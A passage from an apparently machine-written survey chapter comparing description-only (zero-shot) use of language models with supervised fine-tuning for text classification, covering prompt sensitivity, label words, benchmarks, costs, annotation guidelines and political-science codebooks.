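Only T0++ did better with instructive templates than with every other kind, and only when it was given no examples. It still did suspiciously well with some bad templates. It got 78% of the items right when the question was whether the text was grammatical, the same as when the question was whether the hypothesis was justified. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with a template containing a complaint about the inflections of Middle English.

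### How much the few-shot results prove

The few-shot results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Training rewarded the models for judging entailment, whatever the template's wording. A model that took the question about sports news literally would have made many errors, and training would have corrected this. Labelled examples can therefore make an instruction redundant. The T0++ results fit this explanation, since 16 examples were enough to remove the advantage of instructive templates over irrelevant ones. But this does not explain why clear instructions gave no advantage when there were only a few examples.

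Like the instructive templates, the irrelevant ones put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. A premise followed by a quoted claim and a question mark, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers, already looks like a question about whether the claim is true. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks from the irrelevant templates, ALBERT and T0 performed substantially worse. The same change made no difference to T5, so punctuation is only part of the explanation.

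The zero-shot results for T0++ avoid the first problem, because it had not been trained on entailment with those templates. But two sentences with "yes" and "no" as the options may have suggested entailment more strongly than the instruction suggested grammar. In the Bayesian account of prompting, the instruction is only one piece of evidence about the task, and the rest of the prompt can outweigh it.

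### Changing the label words

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template fixed and trained models with 13 different pairs of label words. The pairs fell into four groups: "yes" and "no", similar pairs such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs, in which "no" stood for entailment.

The label words mattered more than the instructions. ALBERT, trained on 32 examples with its best instructive template, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" and "no" kept their usual roles than when they were swapped. T0 did better with a template asking whether the paragraph starts with "the" and the labels "yes" and "no" than with a clear question about entailment and the labels "cat" and "dog". When the labels were arbitrary words, models often struggled to reach 60% accuracy even after 64 examples. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults,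 without verbal instructions, reached 60% within 18 trials of learning which of two arbitrary shapes stood for the larger number of things. The comparison is only rough because comparing quantities is easier than judging entailment.

The models learned slowly when the words were reversed, which is partly a good sign because it means they were sensitive to what "yes" and "no" mean. But they were too sensitive to the particular words, and learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the meaning is nearly the same.

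No template in this experiment explained that "no" now meant entailment, so the models could learn the reversal only from the examples. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model can follow an instruction to reverse its labels. The test of Jev that Tang and Zheng describe comes closer, because the written definitions still showed what the swapped "yes" and "no" meant. The swap would have made no difference if Jev had relied only on the definitions, and its score should have fallen far below 0.5, the result of guessing, if it had relied only on the names. Its score of 0.581 suggests that the names and the definitions had opposite and almost equal effects on its answers. Even in 2026, then, a user should not give an option a name that contradicts its definition.

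### Negated and checkable instructions

Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning while leaving nearly all the words in place. Jang, Ye and Seo tested this on nine tasks in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) by asking for a wrong answer instead of the right one. Larger models did better on the original prompts but worse on the negated ones. We would expect this if the models mostly ignored the negation, because a model that is better at finding the right answer would also give it more often when asked for a wrong one. The pattern held for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, though these models are now very old.

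The task of writing a word without a given letter, from the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, also involves a negative instruction. A five-letter word contains at most five of the 26 letters, so if the forbidden letters are spread evenly over the alphabet, a model that ignored the instruction and wrote any five-letter word would succeed at least 81% of the time. Falcon-7B scored 81% with the wording "does not contain" and 19% with "does not have". The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model obeyed the instruction. The lower score suggests that mentioning the letter made the model more likely to use it, or that many of its answers were not single words.

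Other benchmarks use instructions that a program can check. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. These requirements are fairly arbitrary, so a model's usual answer is unlikely to satisfy them. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model uses the content of its instructions than high accuracy on entailment, where the input and the label words may reveal the task. But the instructions mostly concern the form of the answer, and a model can mention a keyword the required number of times in an essay that doesn't address the request.

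Kelly and colleagues include 52 similar questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, with strict negative or formatting instructions that go against what a model would naturally write. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so these and all the other non-visual questions together accounted for at most 27%. Failures to follow such instructions therefore can't be the main reason current models fall short on the exam.

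### What a response to wording can show about understanding

Webson and Pavlick argue that a model that understands its instructions must do better with good ones than with bad ones. They don't consider this enough to show understanding, since a model might do better because the good instructions resemble its training data, without interpreting them as a person would.

A model that fails this test may still understand the instructions. It may be unable to do the task, however good the instruction is, or it may understand the instruction and not act on it. Webson and Pavlick reply that models that ignored their prompts entirely would have done equally well with every kind of template, and the models did not. A model could still give an instruction too little weight, as T0++ seems to have done with the question about grammar.

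The argument also depends on Webson and Pavlick's untested assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson and others later tested it in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts? It's Complicated* (2023). Like the models, people performed well with irrelevant instructions, since they ignored them and worked out the task for themselves. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not. A model's good results with an irrelevant instruction, such as a remark about zoning, are therefore compatible with humanlike use of instructions, while good results with a misleading one, such as a question about grammar, are not.

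Models with more instruction tuning appear to respond more to the content of their instructions. T0++'s performance differed between more kinds of template than that of the T0 model of the same size. Tamkin and colleagues found stronger evidence using ambiguous sentences, because text-davinci-003 came close to human accuracy on them, which it could not have done by ignoring the instruction.

A user can easily run a similar check by asking a model two questions about the same reviews, such as whether the review mentions prices and whether the customer is delighted. For "You can get better sushi for half the price", the right answers are "yes" and "no", and a model that gives both has responded to the difference between the questions. Reviews like this one, where the right answers differ, are the most useful, because a model that always judged whether the customer was happy would get only one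 of the two questions right.

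## How description-only use compares with supervised training

Someone looking for restaurant reviews that mention prices can either ask a zero-shot model or label some reviews and train a model on them. In 2024, training was the better choice for people who had labels. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared ChatGPT, Claude Opus and Facebook's BART with small BERT-style models fine-tuned for each task. The small models performed better in all four applications when they had a moderate amount of training data. Zero-shot systems have improved since then, and the better choice now depends much more on the task.

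### What a fair comparison needs

Every system should label the same texts, because differences in difficulty between datasets can affect scores more than differences in quality between systems. In the emotion study by Piccolo and colleagues, Jev's macro-F1 was 84.5 on one set of German texts and 48.6 on another.

Results also depend on the prompt and, for trained models, on the random seed, which sets the new output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Piccolo and colleagues trained each of their encoders (BERT-like models that read text in both directions) with three seeds, and the best and worst runs differed by about two points on average. Comparing one prompt with one training run therefore can't show which system is better if their scores are only a point or two apart.

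Researchers should state how much labelled data they used, since a "fine-tuned" model may have been trained on a hundred examples or 25,000. They should include any labels used to choose a prompt or to decide when to stop training.

The test should also include texts unlike the training set. A model trained and tested on tweets that one team collected and labelled can learn the team's habits along with the task, so it may do much worse on Facebook posts that another team labelled. Zero-shot systems can have a similar hidden advantage if they have already seen a dataset's texts or labels. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that two open decision models scored about 0.80 on an emotion dataset, compared with 0.50 for a hosted one. Their lead disappeared on GoEmotions, whose texts and labels they had not seen.

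### Emotions in five languages

The emotion study meets most of these requirements. Piccolo and colleagues gave 12,633 social-media posts to five zero-shot systems, each with four prompts. They also fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, both of which already had some training on emotions. They trained separate copies on each dataset and tested every copy on all the datasets, which gave separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar data. XLM-EMO's original training included two of the ten datasets, so its results cover only the other eight. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

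| System | Ten datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the target dataset | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| tabularisai, as published | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the target dataset | – | 69.0 |
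| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 59.6 |
| XLM-EMO, as published | – | 61.6 |

The three best zero-shot systems came within about one point of the encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset, but the test sets were too small to show that they are equally good. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between Jev and tabularisai ran from 4.0 points in tabularisai's favour to 0.7 points in Jev's, and across all the comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of four to five points. Showing that the two approaches are within two points of each other would have required test sets four to seven times as large, even if the true difference were zero.

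The results also varied widely between datasets. On BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, the three systems beat both encoders by 13 to 16 points. On GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts, they scored 17 to 22 points lower. Most of the other differences were not statistically significant. From this variation, Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset Jev could plausibly score anywhere from 22 points below a fine-tuned encoder to 20 points above it, so the near-tie on average is a poor guide to the result on any particular dataset.

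The amount of training data may explain part of the pattern. GoEmotions has 24,802 training texts, almost six times as many as the next largest dataset, while BRIGHTER has 1,388. But zero-shot systems had no significant advantage on two Italian datasets of about BRIGHTER's size, and GoEmotions may also define joy in an unusual way that a model can learn only from its labels. One large dataset isn't enough to separate these explanations.

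The zero-shot systems did clearly better on unfamiliar data. When the encoders were fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another, tabularisai's score fell by 16 points and XLM-EMO's by 10. The three best zero-shot systems beat these encoders by about 15 and 8 points, respectively. Jev still led by 7.1 and 4.8 points when Piccolo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best fine-tuning dataset for each test. The advantage over XLM-EMO is less certain to hold on other datasets, because it was significant on only one to three of the eight datasets individually.

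Fine-tuning XLM-EMO on the wrong dataset left it two points below the published version. Someone with no labeled data could use the published version as it is, and the best zero-shot systems scored only about six points higher.

### Other tasks and specialised text

Sorting posts into four broad emotions may suit zero-shot systems unusually well. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* They replaced the predictor from each of 24 recent papers with Jev and kept the paper's test data and scoring method. They based Jev's questions on the papers' label definitions and did not tune them on test labels. Jev counted as a replacement if it scored no more than 0.5 points below the paper's method.

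Jev managed this on 12 of 46 test sets. It succeeded on all eight where the paper's method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but on only four of the 38 where it had. In two of those four, the paper's model had trained on only a few examples. Bucher and Martini's finding therefore still holds for most of these tasks, two years and several generations of models later. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly succeeded and failed on the same test sets as Jev, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product. The proportions might differ in another sample, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and picked 15 of the 24 as likely hard cases.

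The table shows some of their results for information extraction and for medical, legal and security texts. Each row uses the paper's own measure, multiplied by 100, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Possible labels | Jev | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIORC800: labelling sentences in biomedical texts | 6 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| MedReadMe: rating the difficulty of medical texts | 6 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
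| MADE: coding problems with medical devices | 1,154 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
| LegalSeg: labelling sentences in legal documents | 7 | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| MATRES: ordering events in the news | 4 | 72.3 | 83.2 |
| Wiki-WD: identifying how two things are related | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| TRAM: identifying techniques used in cyberattacks | 737 | 44.0 | 77.0 |

The tie on BIORC800 is not strictly zero-shot, because Šuppa and Kopčan used labelled development data to set the probability above which Jev's answer counted as "yes", as in the original paper. The gaps in information extraction are large, although a complete system has to find the relevant names and events in the text as well as choose a relation from a list.

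Jev did worse when it had more labels to choose from. Its median score was 87% of the paper's with at most ten possible labels and 61% with a hundred or more. It replaced the paper's method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. Tasks with few labels can still be hard. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* includes a two-label test of predicting whether a conversation will turn hostile. Guessing would score 0.5 on it, and no model without the task's training labels scored above 0.588.

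A zero-shot system can sometimes match a trained system's accuracy by answering only when it is confident and leaving the other items to a person. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this on six test sets where Jev's accuracy was below the paper's. On three of them, Jev usually matched the paper's accuracy while still answering 41% to 87% of the items. This is useful in practice, but the comparison favours Jev because the paper's method had to answer every item and might also have improved by skipping hard ones. Choosing the confidence threshold also required labelled examples.

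### How many labelled examples a description is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tried to express the value of a description as a number of labelled examples. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa. One had a new output layer with an output for each label, as BERT did. The other filled in a blank in a template such as "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", with "yes" and "no" as label words. They trained both on amounts of data ranging from ten examples to the full training set, with four runs for each amount.

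Suppose that the ordinary version needs 400 examples to reach 70% accuracy and the version with a template needs 150. (These numbers are invented.) At that accuracy, the template is worth 250 examples. Le Scao and Rush averaged this difference over the range of accuracies that both versions reached:

advantage = (1 / (a₂ − a₁)) × ∫ [n(ordinary, a) − n(template, a)] da,

where n is the number of examples needed to reach accuracy a, and the integral runs from a₁ to a₂, the lowest and highest accuracies in that range.

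By this measure, the template was worth about 3,500 examples on MultiNLI, 750 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, 280 on RTE and 90 on CB. On WiC, the test of word meanings that GPT-3 failed, the figure was minus 424 examples, meaning the ordinary version learned faster.

Some of this value didn't depend on the meaning of the words. When Le Scao and Rush replaced the label words with random first names, the template was still worth about 3,400 examples on MultiNLI, though the advantage disappeared on RTE. The format alone may help because RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks. Results also usually varied less between sensible templates than between repeated runs of the same template.

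These figures do not measure zero-shot use, because both versions trained on labelled examples. Iqbal and colleagues instead asked how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev, which uses none. They trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on between 100 labels and the full training set, with five random samples of each intermediate size. They also trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. A model had overtaken Jev once the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead was above zero. Scores in the table are macro-F1:

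| Dataset | Classes | Jev | DeBERTa, all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels the adapter needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC: types of question | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64: requests to assistants | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
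| CLINC150: requests to assistants | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |

DeBERTa needed more labels on datasets with more classes. With more classes, the same number of labels gives fewer examples of each, and 100 labels leave 50 of CLINC150's classes with none. Jev was also more accurate on the datasets with many classes, which left less room for improvement. These five datasets can't show which reason matters more. The training schedule may also have made DeBERTa learn more slowly than necessary on HWU64 and CLINC150, although a rerun with a different schedule gave the same ranges.

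The adapter needed fewer labels because Qwen3.5-4B could already do much of the task from its description. With 100 labels on CLINC150, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev, while the adapter was less than three points behind. But the adapter's eventual lead over Jev on CLINC150 was only 0.4 points. In the main experiment, Iqbal and colleagues decided when to stop training by using a development set of almost 3,000 labelled requests, which were not counted in the budget of 2,500 labels. When they held back part of the 2,500 for this purpose instead, the adapter only drew level with Jev.

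The CLINC150 test was also easier than real use would be, because each request came with 18 or 19 options, always including the right one. Šuppa and Kopčan used another version of the dataset, which had 76 options and included requests outside the known categories. On that version, Jev scored 86.0 and the paper's trained method scored 95.7. When Iqbal and colleagues used an automatic system to choose the group of options, it left out the right one for 6% to 7% of requests, and every model lost five or six points of accuracy.

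### What 500 labels can add

Šuppa and Kopčan compared several ways to use about 500 labels on 13 tasks where Jev had scored below the paper's method. They measured how much of that gap each one closed. For example, if Jev scores 60 and the paper's method scores 80, a new score of 75 closes 75% of the gap.

| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the paper's method |
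|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Improving Jev's questions as well | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Training an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 |

To improve the questions, researchers had a language model propose many alternatives and fitted a small statistical model that turned Jev's answers into labels. A question could be useful even if Jev answered it incorrectly, as long as the answers differed between classes. Jev's weights did not change, but the result was no longer zero-shot.

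Besides the 500 labels, every method except adjusting the probabilities used another 376 to 1,000 to choose between versions. Šuppa and Kopčan had also developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test data, which could have inflated the result. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because the improved questions again closed a median of 72% of the gap on the five tasks added later.

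Both studies suggest that someone with a few hundred labeled examples should consider training a large model that can already follow the description. Qwen3.8-27B closed far more of the gap than the encoder did with the same labels, and on most of the datasets Qwen3.5-4B needed fewer labels than DeBERTa to overtake Jev. A small encoder has to learn the classes from the examples, whereas a model that can follow the description needs them mainly to learn where the labels differ from it.

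### Grading answers in English, Spanish and Basque

Researchers also use descriptions to have models judge quality. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) had models grade written answers from 1 to 5 using a written set of criteria. They studied whether training still helps in a language with little text online, using Basque as their example. They trained models on 100,000 graded answers, which they machine-translated from English into Spanish and Basque.

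A fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter version of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, graded answers about as well as zero-shot GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish, and clearly better in Basque. The correlation between its grades and the reference grades was 0.836 in English, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2. It was 0.816 against 0.818 in Spanish, and 0.805 against 0.700 in Basque. The test answers were produced in the same way as the fine-tuned model's training data.

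The result was reversed on FLASK, a test in which people had graded the original answers, whereas the training data and the other test came from GPT models. The fine-tuned Latxa's correlation with the human grades was only 0.393 in English and 0.308 in Basque, compared with 0.684 and 0.606 for GPT-5.2. This small model had scored even lower without training. But training taught the 70-billion-weight version of Latxa to give top marks too often, and it did worse in all three languages. In English, for example, its correlation fell from 0.594 to 0.440.

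Training in Basque therefore gave an advantage only on answers like those in the training set. This agrees with the emotion study, in which a good zero-shot system was a better choice than a model trained on someone else's data. Because the source of the labels matters, a Basque newspaper that wanted to grade readers' summaries could not expect 100,000 grades for machine-written answers to replace grades for a sample of its own readers' summaries.

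### Cost and speed

Decision models are cheap enough that price will rarely determine the choice between description-only use and supervised training. Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of 5 US cents per 1,000 test items for Jev. Piccolo and colleagues estimated about 2 cents per 1,000 requests for each of Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, though they could not verify two of the prices.

The strongest general models cost far more to run than small ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types. It was right 86.0% of the time and cost $4.11 per 1,000 questions. They also tried a cheaper method, using GPT-5.6 Sol only once, to write notes that defined the 77 labels and gave rules for telling similar ones apart. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, then classified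 each question using the most relevant notes. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% with the label names alone to 77.5%, and it cost 6 cents per 1,000 questions. The notes cost $3.40 to prepare, so this method saves money after about 840 questions, but it is 8.5 points less accurate than using GPT-5.6 Sol for every question.

The main cost of supervised training is usually paying for people's time. In an invented example, someone who earns $20 an hour and spends 20 seconds labeling each of 1,000 restaurant reviews would be paid about $111. The same amount would cover classifying over two million reviews with Jev, at 5 cents per 1,000, or about 27,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, at the price above. Computing costs are small by comparison. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, improving Jev's questions cost a median of $1.66, and training the adapter for Qwen3.8-27B took about an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips.

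On a user's own hardware, a small trained model is much faster than a large language model. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, timed models that classify patents on a single graphics chip. The fastest encoder, a version of ModernBERT, handled 93 texts per second. Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, handled 0.73 with an added output layer and 0.23 when it wrote out its answers. At these rates, a million patents would take ModernBERT three hours, and Mistral-7B 16 days with the added layer or 50 days writing out its answers. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had fine-tuned all these models, but a zero-shot model the size of Mistral-7B would be no faster, because it does at least as much computation for each text. The larger models were not clearly more accurate. On patents with five possible labels, ModernBERT's F1 was 0.852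 and Mistral-7B's best was 0.853.

This difference may not matter for occasional requests. Hosted decision services are fast too, and users don't need their own hardware. A company that sorts millions of documents a day has more reason to train a small model, particularly if the labels will stay the same for years. If the question changes every week, such as from prices to delivery times, describing the new task in a sentence is much easier than labelling a new set of reviews.

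### Open-ended work

All these tasks have a fixed list of answers or a numerical scale, but people also use descriptions to ask for reports, research and software. A fine-tuned classifier cannot write a market analysis, so the useful comparison is with a person given the same instructions. Models have become very good at some of this work, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

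Such tasks suit models partly because a program can check much of the result. Work that needs more judgement, such as a research report, is harder to compare. There is no simple test for whether a report covers the key findings, so someone who knows the subject has to read both versions, ideally without knowing which one a model wrote. A clearer description might not fix any weaknesses the reader finds, because a model could follow every instruction and still reuse familiar ideas or stop at its first attempt.

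Having another model grade the reports would be cheaper but may be less reliable. GPT-5.2 was the best grader that Zubiaga and colleagues tested on FLASK, and its grades matched people's only moderately well. A model might also grade its own work higher than a person's, so it would be risky to rely on its grade alone to decide whether its report is good enough.

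## What a written description leaves out

The question "Does the customer mention prices?" leaves unclear how to label reviews such as "Great value for a weekday lunch" or "We spent far too much." Neither of these invented reviews gives a price, and two careful people might label them differently. A few hundred labelled reviews would settle such cases without a written rule. They would also show the form the answer should take, the habits the annotators share and how common each answer is. A trained classifier learns the class frequencies from its data, while a zero-shot model has only its implicit prior, which Iqbal and colleagues found to be far from the true frequencies on financial news and hate speech.

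A poor result, such as one of GPT-3's low zero-shot scores, may mean that the description leaves out information the model needs or that the model can't do the task. A better description fixes only the first problem.

### The last word of a passage

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66% of the words right by simply continuing the text. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. Part of the problem was that the input did not indicate that only one word remained. In the invented example "She handed the letter to her", "older" is a reasonable next word if "brother" follows, but not if it has to be the last word.

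The researchers then added a filter that banned stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". This raised accuracy by 10.6 points, to 63.24%. The filter added nothing to GPT-2's knowledge of stories, so the gain came from information that the input had left out. The omission may have lowered accuracy by more than 10.6 points, because the filter only approximates the real rule and would still allow "older".

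GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues then rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved ones in the prompt, which showed that the answer was always exactly one word. Accuracy rose to 86.4%. Because the format and the examples changed together, the gain can't be credited to either alone. A single example in the new format gave only 72.5%, perhaps because GPT-3 needed several to recognise the pattern. For the smallest model in the family, the new format with several examples lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. Examples can supply missing information only if the model can work out what they have in common.

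People can also need examples to understand a task. Brown and colleagues cite the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves unclear whether to include both men and women, and whether to list past records or only current ones. They add that even careful clarification may not make it clear exactly what the person wants, and they call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. Including a finished table for the 100 metres with the request would remove most of the ambiguity.

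### Labels that mean different things

Information extraction, the task of finding names, events and other items in a text and labelling their types, depends heavily on conventions. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, point out that one well-known dataset counts pronouns as persons and another does not. A model given only the label "person" can't determine which convention to follow, whereas human annotators can look it up in the project's written labelling guidelines.

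Sainz and colleagues therefore trained a model to use such guidelines. They started from Code-LLaMA, Meta's model for programming, and wrote each label as Python code with a definition and a few sample mentions. To stop the model from recognising familiar datasets, they shuffled the labels, left some out, reworded the definitions and replaced some label names with placeholders. The training data came mostly from news and biomedicine, and the zero-shot tests mainly from other fields, such as films, music and cybercrime.

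The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3 F1 on the zero-shot tests when trained with guidelines and 42.3 when trained without them. On the datasets used for training, however, the two versions scored 73.0 and 73.3. The version trained without guidelines had evidently learned the conventions from the labelled examples, so the written rules added nothing there.

The gain varied greatly between labels. F1 rose from 0 to 76.4 for "trailer" in questions about films, but only from 0.4 to 5.1 for "plot". Annotators had no consistent rule for "plot", which they used for murders, vampires and countries of origin alike, so a definition could hardly convey how to apply it.

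Removing the sample mentions lowered the average to 49.9, so they account for 5.4 of the 13 points. Where a dataset's guidelines had no samples, the researchers sometimes took them from its labelled training data, so not all of these results are strictly zero-shot.

General models can use guidelines without this special training. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, asked three models to mark diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts. The short prompt gave the labels and the output format, and the long one added the guidelines written for human annotators. The table shows F1, with credit only for mentions that have exactly the right type, beginning and end:

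| Dataset | Model | Short prompt | With guidelines | With refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Kim and colleagues blame the low scores with the short prompt on unfamiliar conventions, not on a lack of medical knowledge. The difference between the datasets fits this explanation. BC5CDR has only two labels, "chemical" and "disease". NCBI Disease separates specific diseases from classes of disease, and also has labels for combined mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer" and for disease names that modify another noun. A doctor who had not read the guidelines would probably get many of these labels wrong.

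Annotation guidelines also have gaps. Annotation projects usually train new annotators by comparing their labels with reference labels, and *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need for this training shows that the guidelines are deficient. Kim and colleagues automated the process by having a model label ten documents, compare its labels with the human ones, and write a new rule for its most common type of error. In GPT-5's first round on NCBI Disease, the new rule reduced the missed mentions it targeted from seven to one. But refinement could also create new errors, and the overall gain was only one to three points. These results are not zero-shot, because the rules came from ten labelled documents.

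### Codebooks in political science

Political scientists use codebooks, which define each category and give rules for difficult cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme for recording what one political actor does to another. Few people would guess from the category names that the scheme counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding.

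Four open models with seven to nine billion weights had an average macro-F1 of 0.457 when the prompt contained only the names of the 15 categories. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for commonly confused categories raised it to 0.633. For the simpler choice between cooperation and conflict, the full codebook raised macro-F1 only from 0.893 to 0.914, because the names already conveyed most of the necessary information.

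An older zero-shot system scored 0.824 on the 15 categories. It used an entailment model with hypotheses based on the codebook, and a decision tree to separate threats from completed acts. Its designers wrote the hypotheses by hand and may have added knowledge of their own. Still, the score suggests that the codebook contained much of the information the four models needed, and that the models failed to apply it.

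Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found similar failures with three other codebooks. They measured weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Texts | Categories | Original codebook | Reorganised codebook | After training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
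| Protests in the United States | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The reorganised codebooks gave every category the same layout, with a definition, clarifications and, where available, examples. This helped on two of the three datasets, so how a codebook presents its rules matters as well as the rules themselves.

Longer guidelines would not fix some errors, because the model did not follow a rule that was already in the prompt. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence supporting more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. Halterman and Keith also added an artificial rule that a category does not apply to documents that mention elephants. They ran each document with and without the rule, and with and without a sentence about elephants. Mistral-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did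 poorly at labelling all four combinations correctly.

### Following the definition or the name

A model can give the right label without reading its definition if the name is familiar enough. To find out how often this happens, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved every definition in a codebook to a different name. If the definition of a march now belongs to the name "rally", a model that follows the codebook will label marches "rally". They tested Mistral-7B on the same three datasets, with ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind:

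| Texts | New label, as defined | Original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Mistral-7B followed the new definitions about as often as if it had chosen labels at random. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed them for 24.5% of the documents on protests and on violence, but for none of those on manifestos.

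Training on human labels made models more accurate under the original codebook, but it also made them rely more on the original names. Across two models and three datasets, the share of original labels in the rearranged test rose by 5 to 29 points. The share that followed the definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by two points. A research team that trains a model and later revises its codebook may therefore get labels that still follow the old version.

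This is a harsh test, because it is strange for a codebook to call a march a rally, and a person might make mistakes too. A category's name usually matches its definition, so relying on the name does little harm. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can adopt a new boundary for a familiar category, which most codebook revisions require.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models judge whether posts were toxic, hateful or offensive, sometimes giving them a definition borrowed from another dataset. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, made the models flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. A broad definition from online gaming made them flag too many, by 13 points. Although the definitions changed the models' judgments, their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and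 91% whichever definition they had, so users could not tell from it that a definition was wrong.

The correct definition helped little, raising average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. One of the borrowed definitions did slightly better, at 82.6%. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts together corrected 34.8% of the errors that the models made when given only the task's name, but only 20.8% of such errors made with more than 90% confidence. Models tended to do better on a dataset if the description of toxicity they gave in answer to an open question resembled the dataset's definition. A user might therefore ask a model to define a term before relying on a supplied definition to change how the model applies it.

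Labelled examples can influence a model's classifications more than the written definition does. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a rearranged codebook together with the labelled texts most similar to the one it had to classify. Weighted F1 under the new definitions was at most 0.025 when those examples kept their old labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when they had the new ones. Much of the help from such examples requires no understanding of the category, though. With the original codebooks, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples gave 74% to 93% of the improvement on the violence and manifesto tasks.

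### Requirements that nobody states

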